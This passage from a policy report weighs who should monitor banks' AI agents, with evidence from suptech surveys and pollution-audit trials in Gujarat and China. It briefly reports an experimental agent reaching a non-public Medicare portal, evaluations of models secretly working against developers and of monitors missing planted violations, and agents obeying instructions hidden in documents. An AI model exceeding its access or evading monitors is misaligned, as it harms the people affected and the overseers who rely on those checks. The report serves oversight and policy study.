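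| National regulator | What the law lets it demand from firms in the country | Taxpayers, or a levy on banks | High, though the government may interfere | Records, corrections and fines, where the law provides for them |
| Shared service | What its members' laws let them send | Member countries or donors | High, though large funders may have influence | Nothing, unless members give it powers |

These are typical arrangements, and a contract or a new law could change most of them. The basic difficulty is that the bank has the best data, the regulator has the legal powers, and the developer and the shared service probably have the most expertise.

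### Developers

A developer can see patterns that no single customer can. If thirty banks rent the same model, the developer might notice that the model treats unusual spellings as fraud at all of them. The developer can also read the full chain of thought when its customers get only a summary. However, it doesn't see what a clerk did after the agent refused someone, and its contracts may forbid it from keeping customers' data.

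A government that leaves detection to the developer must also wait for the developer to notice and report a problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government in September. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes the agent as experimental and reports that it reached non-public information.

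Australia is rich and its government had helped run international tests of AI agents, but it still depended on OpenAI to learn of the intrusion. More monitoring of AI systems in use in Australia would probably not have helped, because the agent was not an Australian organisation's product and OpenAI held its trace. The best evidence available to Australia would have been the portal's record of visits, so a government with few resources might start by checking such records for automated visitors. One case can't show how often developers miss intrusions, and the public is more likely to hear about the ones developers find.

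### Evaluators inside the developer

Outsiders could check a developer's work if the developer gave them access. In September 2026, Anthropic promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies have since started programmes, though OpenAI's is narrower than what Altman promised.

Anthropic began with Accenture, a consultancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Over 100 researchers, practitioners and organisational leaders had objected to this kind of relationship in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies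 they assess, and no payment that depends on their findings.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had started to receive employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessments. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it depends less on Anthropic's money than a contractor would. Few non-profits in developing countries could fund their own work like that.

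OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

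The terms limit what these assessors can learn and publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

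In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

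Even full access of this kind would help a regulator in a small country only indirectly. The assessors at OpenAI are studying how models behave in training and inside the company, not how a bank abroad uses them. The most useful result might come from METR's work on OpenAI's monitors, which OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to have assessed again after an earlier stress test. If METR published the share of planted violations that the monitors missed, a regulator could judge how far to rely on a developer's assurance that it had seen no problems. But the regulator would have no right to demand that figure, and the companies could end the programmes whenever they chose.

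### The bank and the assessor it hires

The bank is the easiest place to put a monitor because it has the complete trace, knows which customers complained, and can stop the agent the same day. But it also has a reason not to look closely, since every wrongful refusal it finds may cost it money. The checkpoints in Singapore's SAFR framework, described earlier, would put banks in this position.

Governments can deploy agents too. In Digital Watch's transcript of the New Delhi session, Josephine Teo described a joint sandbox, or controlled trial, in which Singapore's government tests AI agents with Google. She argued that a government would have little credibility in governing agents if it had not tried them itself, and that its own uses are high-risk because an agent might act on wrong information about someone's health or benefits. A regulator with no experience of traces could learn to read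 them by starting with an agent that its own government runs.

An outside assessor brings skills that the bank lacks. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, is the best-documented attempt to create a market for such work. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and from ten industries including banking and health care. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency.

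The pilot accepted only systems that were live or about to go live, and the tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed the system. It tested whole applications, which is what the bank's regulator would need. However, 12 of the 17 applications served an organisation's own staff, not the public. Participants mostly wrote their own test questions and had people or LLM judges assess the answers. They seldom used ready-made questions except to check for unsafe content. The foundation concluded that purely human evaluation would not scale, but that LLM judges need careful design and calibration by people. It also considers it necessary to examine an agent's intermediate steps.

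The pilot became a permanent sandbox in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation (2026). One pair tested an internal chatbot for the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank. They used Thai, English, mixtures of the two and Thai written in Roman letters, which is closer to how people write than most translated tests are.

However, a regulator would learn very little from the sandbox. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results belong to the company and its tester. IMDA and other regulators do not see them unless the company or tester asks and the regulator agrees. Companies can keep regulators out, and nobody receives a certificate. These rules probably make companies more willing to take part. But if the fictional bank joined and its tester found the spelling problem, the central bank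 might never hear about it.

The organisers do not charge for introductions or advice, but testers may charge the companies. Singapore has been working on funding part of those fees. One condition is that the testing be done in Singapore.

Singapore is now also accrediting testers. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the scheme will assess firms' technical skill, standing and finances, free of charge. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists it among three initiatives that IMDA announced on 14 October, including a guide to testing agents. A regulator elsewhere could use Singapore's list of accredited firms instead of judging their competence itself, although accreditation in Singapore would not show that a firm has relevant local knowledge, such as familiarity with Kenyan surnames.

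### The regulator or a shared service

A regulator's advantage is that it can compel companies to cooperate. American authorities have recently turned to such powers after agents caused trouble. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI developers, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI, describing the attack on the software company Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over documents, which no embedded assessor can do. Most other countries are unlikely to be able to use such powers against an American developer, but they have them over their own banks.

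A central bank could therefore run its own monitor by requiring banks to supply traces as a condition of their licences. At the earlier estimate of 3.8 terabytes a year for one bank's agent, twelve similar banks would produce about 46 terabytes a year. The central bank could afford to store that much, but holding it would be dangerous because it would include a photograph of almost everyone who had applied for an account. Criminals would want this data, and so might a government trying to find out where its opponents bank.

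The regulator could run its monitor on the bank's computers and collect only the verdicts, not the traces. The bank might then leave awkward cases out of the traces. The national identity register can keep its own count of the agent's lookups, which an examiner could compare with the traces to check for omissions.

A service shared by several countries would spread the cost of engineers and computing power. The nearest working example is the network of AI safety institutes whose joint tests in up to ten languages were described in the previous section. Those tests used invented tasks instead of customers' data, so the members did not have to share anything sensitive. A more ambitious proposal is an "IAEA for AI", a body that would monitor advanced AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. For account-opening agents, a group of neighbouring central banks would be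 a more realistic start.

### Legal obstacles to getting the traces

If the bank rents an American model, part of each trace may be on servers in the United States. Dias warns that the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act can stop American companies from giving the content of people's communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form. The main exceptions she gives are a mutual legal assistance treaty and an agreement under the US CLOUD Act. Both routes exist mainly for criminal investigations and work case by case, so they might produce one fraudster's messages after some months, but not a daily supply of traces.

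The obstacle is smaller if the regulator asks the bank instead of the developer. The American law restricts the company that stores or carries the communications, and allows disclosure with the consent of certain people, including a sender or recipient. A bank that keeps its own copy can hand it over under its own country's law. The regulator should therefore require the bank to record every trace locally from the first day. Even then, the bank can't supply anything the developer never showed it, such as the full chain of thought.

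Countries' own laws can be just as restrictive. Data localisation rules require companies to keep some data within the country, so a monitor in Nairobi might not be allowed to read traces from a bank in a neighbouring state. Dias describes how the Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence (AICE) Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, dealt with this problem when it assessed AI safety. It combined blockchain cryptography with federated learning, which trains a model where the data are stored and sends back only the model updates. Both were costly and extremely difficult to set up.

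Dias argues that anonymising the data could have protected privacy just as well at far lower cost, but that Kenya's data protection act and localisation rules elsewhere in the region ruled this out. Her claim about privacy is plausible for simple statistics but doubtful for traces. The bank can still link the codes in its traces to customers, so the data are not truly anonymous. In a small town, an age, an occupation and a refused loan may be enough to identify someone.

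A shared monitor may not need federated learning, because it doesn't have to train on anyone's data. Each country could run its own copy on local computers and send the others only counts, such as refusals by province. This would satisfy many localisation rules, but the shared team could no longer open a trace to find out why a verdict was wrong, so local examiners would have to do that.

Regulators can also rely on reports instead of traces. Dias notes that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to give authorities documentation on their models and to assess whether systems conform to its rules. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Regulators need little money or technical skill to collect these reports.

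They also arrive late and contain only what the company noticed. With monthly reports, the earlier fault that turned away 20 honest customers a day could affect about 600 people before the next report. The deadline for reporting incidents starts only when the company becomes aware of them, so it doesn't help with faults that nobody has found. This partly explains the delay in the Medicare case. A regulator could make reports more useful by keeping the right to demand the traces behind any figure in them.

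Some governments may be afraid to ask for data. The EU's rules for foreign AI companies drew threats of tariffs and other trade measures. Dias expects that developing countries with similar rules could face similar threats, and that those dependent on aid would find them harder to resist. She gives no example of a developing country that has suffered retaliation for AI rules, but fear of it could deter a government even if it were unfounded. Rules for local banks would be less provocative than rules for foreign developers and would reach most of the same traces.

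### Depending on a foreign model

Even a regulator with all the traces it wants may need someone else's model to analyze them. In mid-2026, a shutdown made two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unavailable for 18 days. A monitor that used one of them as its LLM judge would have lost that judge for the same period.

At 5,000 applications a day, the bank's agent would have handled 90,000 during the shutdown. A simple first check on local computers could have kept running. If it flagged 2% of traces, 1,800 would have been waiting for the judge when the shutdown ended. Examiners would have needed 300 hours to read them instead, at 10 minutes each. If the regulator kept the traces, the judge could have worked through them afterwards, but a customer wrongly refused on the first day would have waited more than two weeks for anyone to notice.

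The regulator could have switched to another model, but it would first have had to run the new model on the old test traces, as with any change of judge.

The worst case would be a bank whose own agent ran on the same model as the regulator's monitor. If that model became unavailable, the bank might rush to a substitute with little testing while the monitor was out of action. A regulator should therefore avoid depending on the same supplier as the banks it supervises, which would also somewhat reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

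Open-weight models are the main alternative. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run and adapt the model on their own computers. Dias considers these models especially valuable for developing countries because they cost less to build on and reduce reliance on foreign vendors. They also suit a monitor because no supplier can switch off a copy that the regulator already has, the traces can stay in the country, and the judge changes only when the regulator changes it.

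They could also make monitoring cheaper if the banks used them, because a bank could then run the cheapest first check described earlier, which reads the model's internal calculations.

But an open-weight judge may be less accurate. In the joint test of agents, the smaller open judge did worse in Hindi than the larger closed one. A comparison of two models is weak evidence about open models in general, and a regulator could test newer ones on its own traces. The regulator would also have to pay for hardware and for somebody to maintain it. If it rented the hardware from a foreign cloud company, it would still depend on a foreign supplier, though one that is easier to replace.

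Openness creates security problems too. Dias warns that fine-tuning can introduce harmful data into a model and that changing its weights can cause new kinds of failure. A bank that knew which open model the regulator used could also download it and revise its refusal letters until they passed. The regulator could make this harder by keeping its criteria and test cases secret. It might be sensible to use an open-weight judge every day and a stronger closed one for a sample of difficult cases. If the closed model were shut down, the monitor would be less accurate but could keep running.

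### Testing once for many countries

A company that sells the same agent in thirty countries would prefer to test it once. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* presents this as an advantage of Singapore's sandbox, where companies use shared benchmarks instead of fragmented national rules. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), the standard would make results easier to reproduce and compare across countries, but such standards usually take several years to complete.

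Shared tests could save poorer countries a lot of work. Suppose a general test of account-opening agents took 400 hours to build, and each country needed another 100 hours to add its own languages and rules. Ten countries working separately would spend 5,000 hours in total, but 1,400 if they shared the general test. A small country might also have more influence over a multinational company if it acted with the other nine.

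Vukosi Marivate's remarks at the New Delhi session point to a risk of such savings. He argued that policymakers in each country need the capacity to understand labour law, data governance and the monitoring of running systems. Without it, he said, the result is a more automated direction that is "not necessarily what the values of those people actually are". This concern applies to monitors because their designers choose the criteria. If the designers of a shared monitor define fairness as equal repayment among approved borrowers, every country that uses it adopts that definition, and a regulator without trained staff may not realise that other definitions exist.

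The moderator, Madhulika Srikumar, described Singapore's aim as "test once and comply globally" and asked what would keep it from excluding the Global South. Marivate called the question hard. He suggested that some high-level safety tests might work centrally, but thought tests of what individual users experience would have to happen closer to those users. At his own start-up, he said, testing depends on the client, the source of its data and its operational needs. Digital Watch's summary presents his answer as a critique of Singapore's model, but the transcript is milder.

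The two positions are compatible if a shared test covers only what countries agree on. Every central bank would want to know whether an agent opens accounts without checking the identity register, or obeys instructions hidden in a customer's document. Each country could then add its own tests for caste, surnames or reporting thresholds. But these local tests might never get built, because a company that has passed the international test will ask why it needs another, and an understaffed regulator may be unable to explain.

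Countries also need a way to challenge a shared monitor's findings. A team at a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South coded 128 arms-control agreements for access (the authority to inspect), burden (the work of reporting and complying) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden tended to rise together, while recourse lagged behind both. Agreements between two parties combined strong inspection powers with heavy obligations. Agreements among many countries gave members more room for consultation but weaker powers to inspect.

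This evidence is only suggestive. It comes from a short project, and counting an agreement's mechanisms doesn't show which countries they burden most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, looks mild by that measure, but it subjected countries without nuclear weapons to inspection and didn't put the nuclear powers' arsenals under the same scrutiny. Arms control also concerns rival states, whereas a shared monitor would mostly check companies. Still, the pattern is a plausible risk for a service in which the richest member writes the criteria and the others supply the traces.

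The members could reduce that risk in the founding agreement. It could give a flagged bank's home regulator the right to see the trace and the criterion, run the case through its own judge, and have local examiners overrule the verdict. The regulator could also challenge a clean result when customers' complaints suggested a problem. If the monitor ran on an open-weight model, each member could keep a working copy, so a country that lost a dispute could leave and still check its banks.

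## Does automated supervision help when the supervisor is weak?

Automated supervision can help an understaffed regulator, but mainly where somebody already acts on what it measures. No published field trial appears to have tested whether an AI monitor helps an AI regulator that is short of staff or money. The closest evidence comes from financial supervision and pollution control. Financial supervisors have automated much of their work but have seldom measured the results. In pollution control, economists have studied the effects of automatic sensors and reformed audits, mostly in India and China.

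### Which financial supervisors use suptech

*AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a July 2026 brief from CGAP, a financial-inclusion group housed at the World Bank, reports that 197 financial authorities in 140 countries use at least one suptech tool. The share is 85% in advanced economies and 53% in emerging and developing ones. The brief's summary presents these as shares using AI-powered suptech, while its main text gives them for suptech of any kind. The main text is more plausible, because the same survey found that only 30% of 120 authorities in emerging and developing economies were piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis, up from 17% in 2024.

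Much suptech is therefore simpler than anything in the previous sections. The Bank of Ghana, for instance, has an online system that makes licensing more efficient. A World Bank survey that CGAP cites covered 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies. None of the 17 African authorities had yet used AI for core supervisory work.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial regulators in rich and poor countries. About half (48%) were only exploring AI or not using it, 33% were piloting it and 18% were expanding its use. Their most common supervisory uses, including pilots, were detecting market misconduct (31%), checking controls against money laundering (27%) and protecting consumers (25%).

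In two of CGAP's examples, someone had a use for such a tool's findings before the tool produced them. In India, CGAP and the Reserve Bank's innovation hub used language-processing software to find harmful, unregulated lending apps, which then went on a watch list. Australia's securities regulator uses AI to spot misleading investment promotions and unlicensed financial influencers, and its findings lead to takedowns and public alerts.

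### What holds them back

Money is a more common obstacle in poorer countries. CGAP reports that 60% of authorities in emerging and developing economies worry that their suptech budgets are inadequate, compared with 36% in advanced economies. About 40% of authorities in the poorer economies lack IT capacity or data analysis skills.

Legal obstacles are at least as widespread. More than 60% of authorities in the poorer group name data protection, privacy and security among the main barriers to using AI. In the World Bank's survey, 35% faced legal barriers to using cloud services. An authority facing those barriers would have to buy hardware for an LLM judge or get the law changed before it could rent computing power, however cheap the rental.

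CGAP also identifies supervisors' working practices as an obstacle. Most authorities in emerging and developing economies have adopted risk-based supervision, sending examiners where the danger is greatest, but only a few have changed how they work to match. If examiners still visit every bank on a fixed schedule, a monitor that ranks banks by risk will not change which banks they visit.

Sharing a tool can lower the cost. Twenty-one central banks in Africa and Asia already share the Banking Supervision Application, and they plan to add AI to it. Their group would be an easier place to try a shared monitor than a new international body, since its members already run software together.

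### What suptech has changed

Most evidence of benefits comes from the authorities that use the tools. In the survey that CGAP cites, 71% of authorities in emerging and developing economies said suptech had effectively automated and streamlined their work, 64% said it had made data more accurate, and 62% said it had improved their ability to detect and reduce risks. An authority that has just spent scarce money on a tool has reasons to report that it works. It may also not know whether the tool works, since 63% of the regulators in the Cambridge survey said they found it hard to measure the value of AI.

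CGAP describes a study by Degryse and colleagues (2025) of the Central Bank of Brazil's use of suptech. The technology revealed inconsistencies in how banks reported their risks. The banks responded by reducing lending to less creditworthy firms, although the central bank had not told them to take fewer risks. Those firms' economic performance suffered.

Better measurement therefore changed behaviour without a new order or a fine. But the banks had just learned that their supervisor could see their mistakes, and it had the power to punish them later. Brazil's central bank is also a poor example of a weak supervisor, so the result is better evidence of what detection can do for an authority that banks already take seriously.

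The firms that lost credit are also relevant to the fictional bank. If a monitor flagged only the accounts that the bank's agent had wrongly opened for fraudsters, the bank's easiest response would be to make the agent refuse more people, including more honest customers with provincial spellings. The monitor would have to count wrongful refusals too, or it could make the original problem worse.

### Supervising banks and supervising their AI

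All of these tools supervise banks or people who sell financial products. They might read a bank's accounts, payments or advertisements, but they don't check how its AI agent reached a decision, so even a central bank with excellent suptech could miss the wrongful refusals.

Regulators have made much less progress in supervising banks' AI. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025) summarises an October 2025 report that found many financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the weaknesses that AI creates. CGAP, citing the Cambridge data, reports that 59% of authorities do not monitor AI for discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias, but it is unclear from CGAP's wording whether this refers to banks' AI or the authorities' own.

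The closest case to a regulator using an AI monitor comes from securities markets. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the International Organization of Securities Commissions finalised a toolkit for supervising AI in May 2026. According to the toolkit, some of the organization's members are experimenting with AI that assesses and oversees other AI systems, which it calls "AI as a judge". The Asian Banker reports no results from these experiments.

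A regulator that already has suptech would still find it easier to start, because it would have staff used to handling automated alerts and a secure way to receive data from banks. It would mainly lack the traces and the people who can interpret them.

### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, endorsed a form of AI monitoring AI in June 2026. Human oversight is the tenth of twelve practices for financial institutions in its consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). One form of this oversight is "AI-in-the-loop", in which software monitors an AI system's performance and alerts people, who stay in control. The FSB thought this might become warranted as institutions used AI for more purposes.

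Its reason was that people cannot keep up with agents. According to The Asian Banker, the draft acknowledged that watching agents in real time becomes less practical as their numbers grow, and that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. Checking those steps might require another agent. The FSB wrote in its advice on agents that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or performed by AI, but that "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability".

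The draft also contained checks on staff. It said that the people who monitor a system after release should not be the ones who designed it, and that institutions should look into cases where staff approve everything an agent recommends, or override it so often that something must be wrong with the agent. A bank that followed this advice would have records that an examiner could ask to see.

One respondent, the advisory firm MSP Advisory, objected that wherever human control breaks down, the FSB's draft relaxed the control instead of redesigning it. The firm wanted "decorrelation" to be a design requirement wherever AI oversees AI, so that the monitor's mistakes would not coincide with those of the system it checks. The tests in which judges shared each other's errors support this objection, but they also suggest that such independence is hard to achieve.

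The final guidance, published on 15 October, put more weight on human oversight. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB warned that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. This is a reason to keep monitoring agents after approval.

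None of this is evidence that agents can monitor AI systems effectively. In the draft's fraud detection case study, for example, the agent monitors payments, not AI systems. It proposes rules for spotting fraud, and analysts approve each one before use. The bank says the system helped cut its fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year, but there was no comparison group. The bank was also able to build the system in three months, which suggests it has engineering capacity that a weak supervisor may lack.

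The guidance is also for financial institutions, not their supervisors, and the FSB did not intend it as an international standard. In effect, the FSB is asking banks to consider monitoring their own agents. A small central bank could use the list as questions for its next inspection, but it would still depend on the bank it inspects for the answers.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Pollution control offers what finance lacks, which is trials with comparison groups. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires plants that are likely to pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement over two years. Their trial covered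 473 plants and changed four things for a random group of about half of them:

- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

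Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't.

The plants' emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a unit based on how much emissions vary between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The trial introduced no new penalty, but the regulator could already close plants, and it mostly reserved its costly penalties for extreme violations. The plants that cut emissions most were therefore the ones at greatest risk of a costly penalty if their pollution was reported honestly.

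The old auditors had the equipment they needed, but they also had a reason to misreport its readings, which a better instrument would not have removed. An assessor with an excellent AI monitor would have the same reason to misreport if the bank chose and paid the assessor. The engineers' repeat measurements would be easy to copy, for example by having an examiner reread 50 traces a month that the assessor had passed. But the trial made all four changes together, so it can't show whether repeat measurements would be enough without the change in who pays.

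### More inspections, same penalties

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports on a second trial in Gujarat. The regulator tried the simplest response to weak supervision by raising the number of inspections at a random group of plants to the minimum that its rules prescribed.

The treated plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the standards. This was a success by the measures a regulator might put in its annual report, but the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters (those with emissions at least five times the limit) or to impose a costly penalty. Compliance rose only slightly, and average emissions did not fall significantly.

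This is partly because the regulator's officials had previously used their own knowledge to choose inspections, visiting plants they suspected of serious violations. The extra inspections went to plants at random, so on average they were less likely to reach an extreme polluter and cost the plant only about half as much.

The most obvious use of an AI monitor, finding more faults, may achieve little. If a monitor found twice as many minor faults in banks' agents, the regulator would look busier, but the banks might have little reason to change anything.

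### Sensors with and without a market

Continuous sensors are the closest physical equivalent to a monitor that reads every trace. Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, tested them in Surat, a city in Gujarat. All 317 plants in the trial had sensors in their chimneys to measure particulates. The trial varied how the regulator used the readings.

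For about half the plants, chosen at random, the readings determined how much they owed. Each of these plants needed enough permits to cover its total emissions and could buy more from other plants or sell those it didn't need. If it came up short, it lost money from a deposit it had paid. The remaining plants had the same sensors but stayed under the old rules, which limited the concentration of particulates and relied on officials to pursue violations.

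Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than the comparison plants. They held enough permits 99% of the time, while the comparison plants met their standards only 66% of the time. Those two percentages measure compliance with different rules, so the difference in emissions is better evidence. The market also lowered the cost of a given reduction in emissions by an estimated 11%, because plants that could reduce emissions cheaply made more of the reductions.

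Because both groups had sensors, the trial does not show whether sensors alone reduced emissions. Plants under continuous measurement still broke the old standards a third of the time. The difference between the groups came from attaching a price and an almost automatic penalty to the readings. The market's design also suited a regulator with few staff, because officials did not have to build a case against each plant that ran short of permits.

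### Automated air monitors in China

In China, automating air quality monitoring mainly exposed false reporting by local governments. Local officials had run the stations, and the central government judged those officials partly on the readings. From 2012, the central government replaced manual reporting with automatic monitors that sent it readings directly. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compares reported pollution just before and just after each station switched, making 654 comparisons in all.

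Reported concentrations of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no similar jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Underreporting had been worse in poorer cities. If the same is true of countries, accurate monitors would improve reporting most in the poorest ones.

Even without any penalty, the new figures led people to search online more often for face masks and air filters. They had apparently been buying too little protection because they didn't know how bad the air was. Publishing a monitor's findings might similarly help the bank's customers, for instance if people in the province learned from them to bring a second document. But the researchers did not test whether automation led factories to pollute less.

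Axbard and Deng (2024) found in *Informed Enforcement* that where the central government had placed monitors, local officials took more action against firms and chose their targets better, and pollution fell. Most of the effect came from officials whose performance assessments gave them a reason to care. The effect was also stronger where officials had less room to manipulate the data. The monitors worked by putting pressure on the supervisors as well as the polluters. A finance ministry could do something similar by publishing how many of a monitor's confirmed findings its central bank had acted on.

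### Why finding more violations may change nothing

These results fit a simple model. A firm that is deciding whether to break a rule faces an expected penalty of

E = d × s × F

where d is the chance that the regulator detects the violation, s is the chance that a detected violation leads to a penalty, and F is the size of the penalty. If s is zero, a perfect monitor has no effect on E.

A monitor can also raise d and lower s by the same factor, which leaves E unchanged. Suppose the banks in a country commit 1,000 violations a year. The regulator detects 50 of them and has enough lawyers to pursue 20, with a penalty of $10,000 each. Then d is 5%, s is 40%, and E is $200. If a monitor detects 500 violations but the regulator can still pursue only 20, detection rises to 50%, the chance of a penalty after detection falls to 4%, and E is still $200.

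There are two solutions. One is to make it easier for the regulator to respond to violations, as the market in Surat did. If a simpler procedure let the regulator penalise 250 of the 500 violations, E would rise to $2,500. For violations with a clear numerical rule, such as failing to report a large cash deposit, a fixed charge might work. For wrongful refusals, an automatic fine would be unfair because the monitor might be wrong, but the regulator could require the bank to have a clerk reconsider every flagged application within a week. A mistaken flag would then take up only a few minutes of the clerk's time.

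The other way is to choose cases better. Suppose the regulator always pursues the most serious violations it knows about. Raising detection from 5% to 50% would increase the number it finds among the 20 worst from one to ten on average, without hiring anyone. The banks responsible for those 20 would face ten times the risk of being pursued, even though the average risk across all violations was unchanged. This works only if the monitor can tell which violations are serious. Gujarat's officials could judge this from experience, but the random inspections made no use of that judgment.

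The model leaves out reputation, customers' reactions and honest mistakes. The bank's managers may not know that their agent refuses people over two letters of a surname, and might fix the fault without any threat if they learned of it. Automated supervision could help even a powerless regulator in such cases. It would help least where the fault is profitable, such as an agent that quietly refuses customers who are expensive to serve.

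### Where the comparison with pollution breaks down

Because particulate emissions are a defined physical quantity, the engineers in Gujarat could settle a dispute by measuring a chimney's emissions again, and a plant could ask them to do so. But many harms from AI depend on judgement, so running the LLM judge again would not settle whether a refusal letter gave an adequate reason.

Pollution from different plants is also interchangeable enough to trade. The regulator in Surat cared about total emissions, so one plant could emit more if another emitted less. But no regulator would let one bank pay another for the right to refuse 100 honest customers, even if the second bank had refused fewer than its quota.

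Violations were also far more common in Gujarat than they are likely to be in most AI monitoring. With 59% of plants over the limit, about 93% of alerts would be correct even from a crude monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The regulator in Gujarat had trouble acting on true findings. Where violations are rare, a regulator of AI systems might first spend most of its reviewers' time discarding false findings.

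Gujarat's pollution regulator had too few inspections and unreliable auditors, but it had the legal power to shut plants, and outside researchers helped design and run the trials. A central bank with few examiners is in a similar position. An AI office that a government has announced but not yet given any powers is in a different position, and none of these studies tested how better measurement would affect such an office.

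The comparison with Surat is closest where the law already states a duty as a number or a plain fact, such as whether the bank reported a deposit or looked up a customer in the register. It holds only partly for unequal treatment. A monitor can count refusals by province about as objectively as a sensor measures smoke, but Surat's limit was set before the sensors were installed, and nobody has yet set a limit on how much a bank's refusals may differ between provinces.
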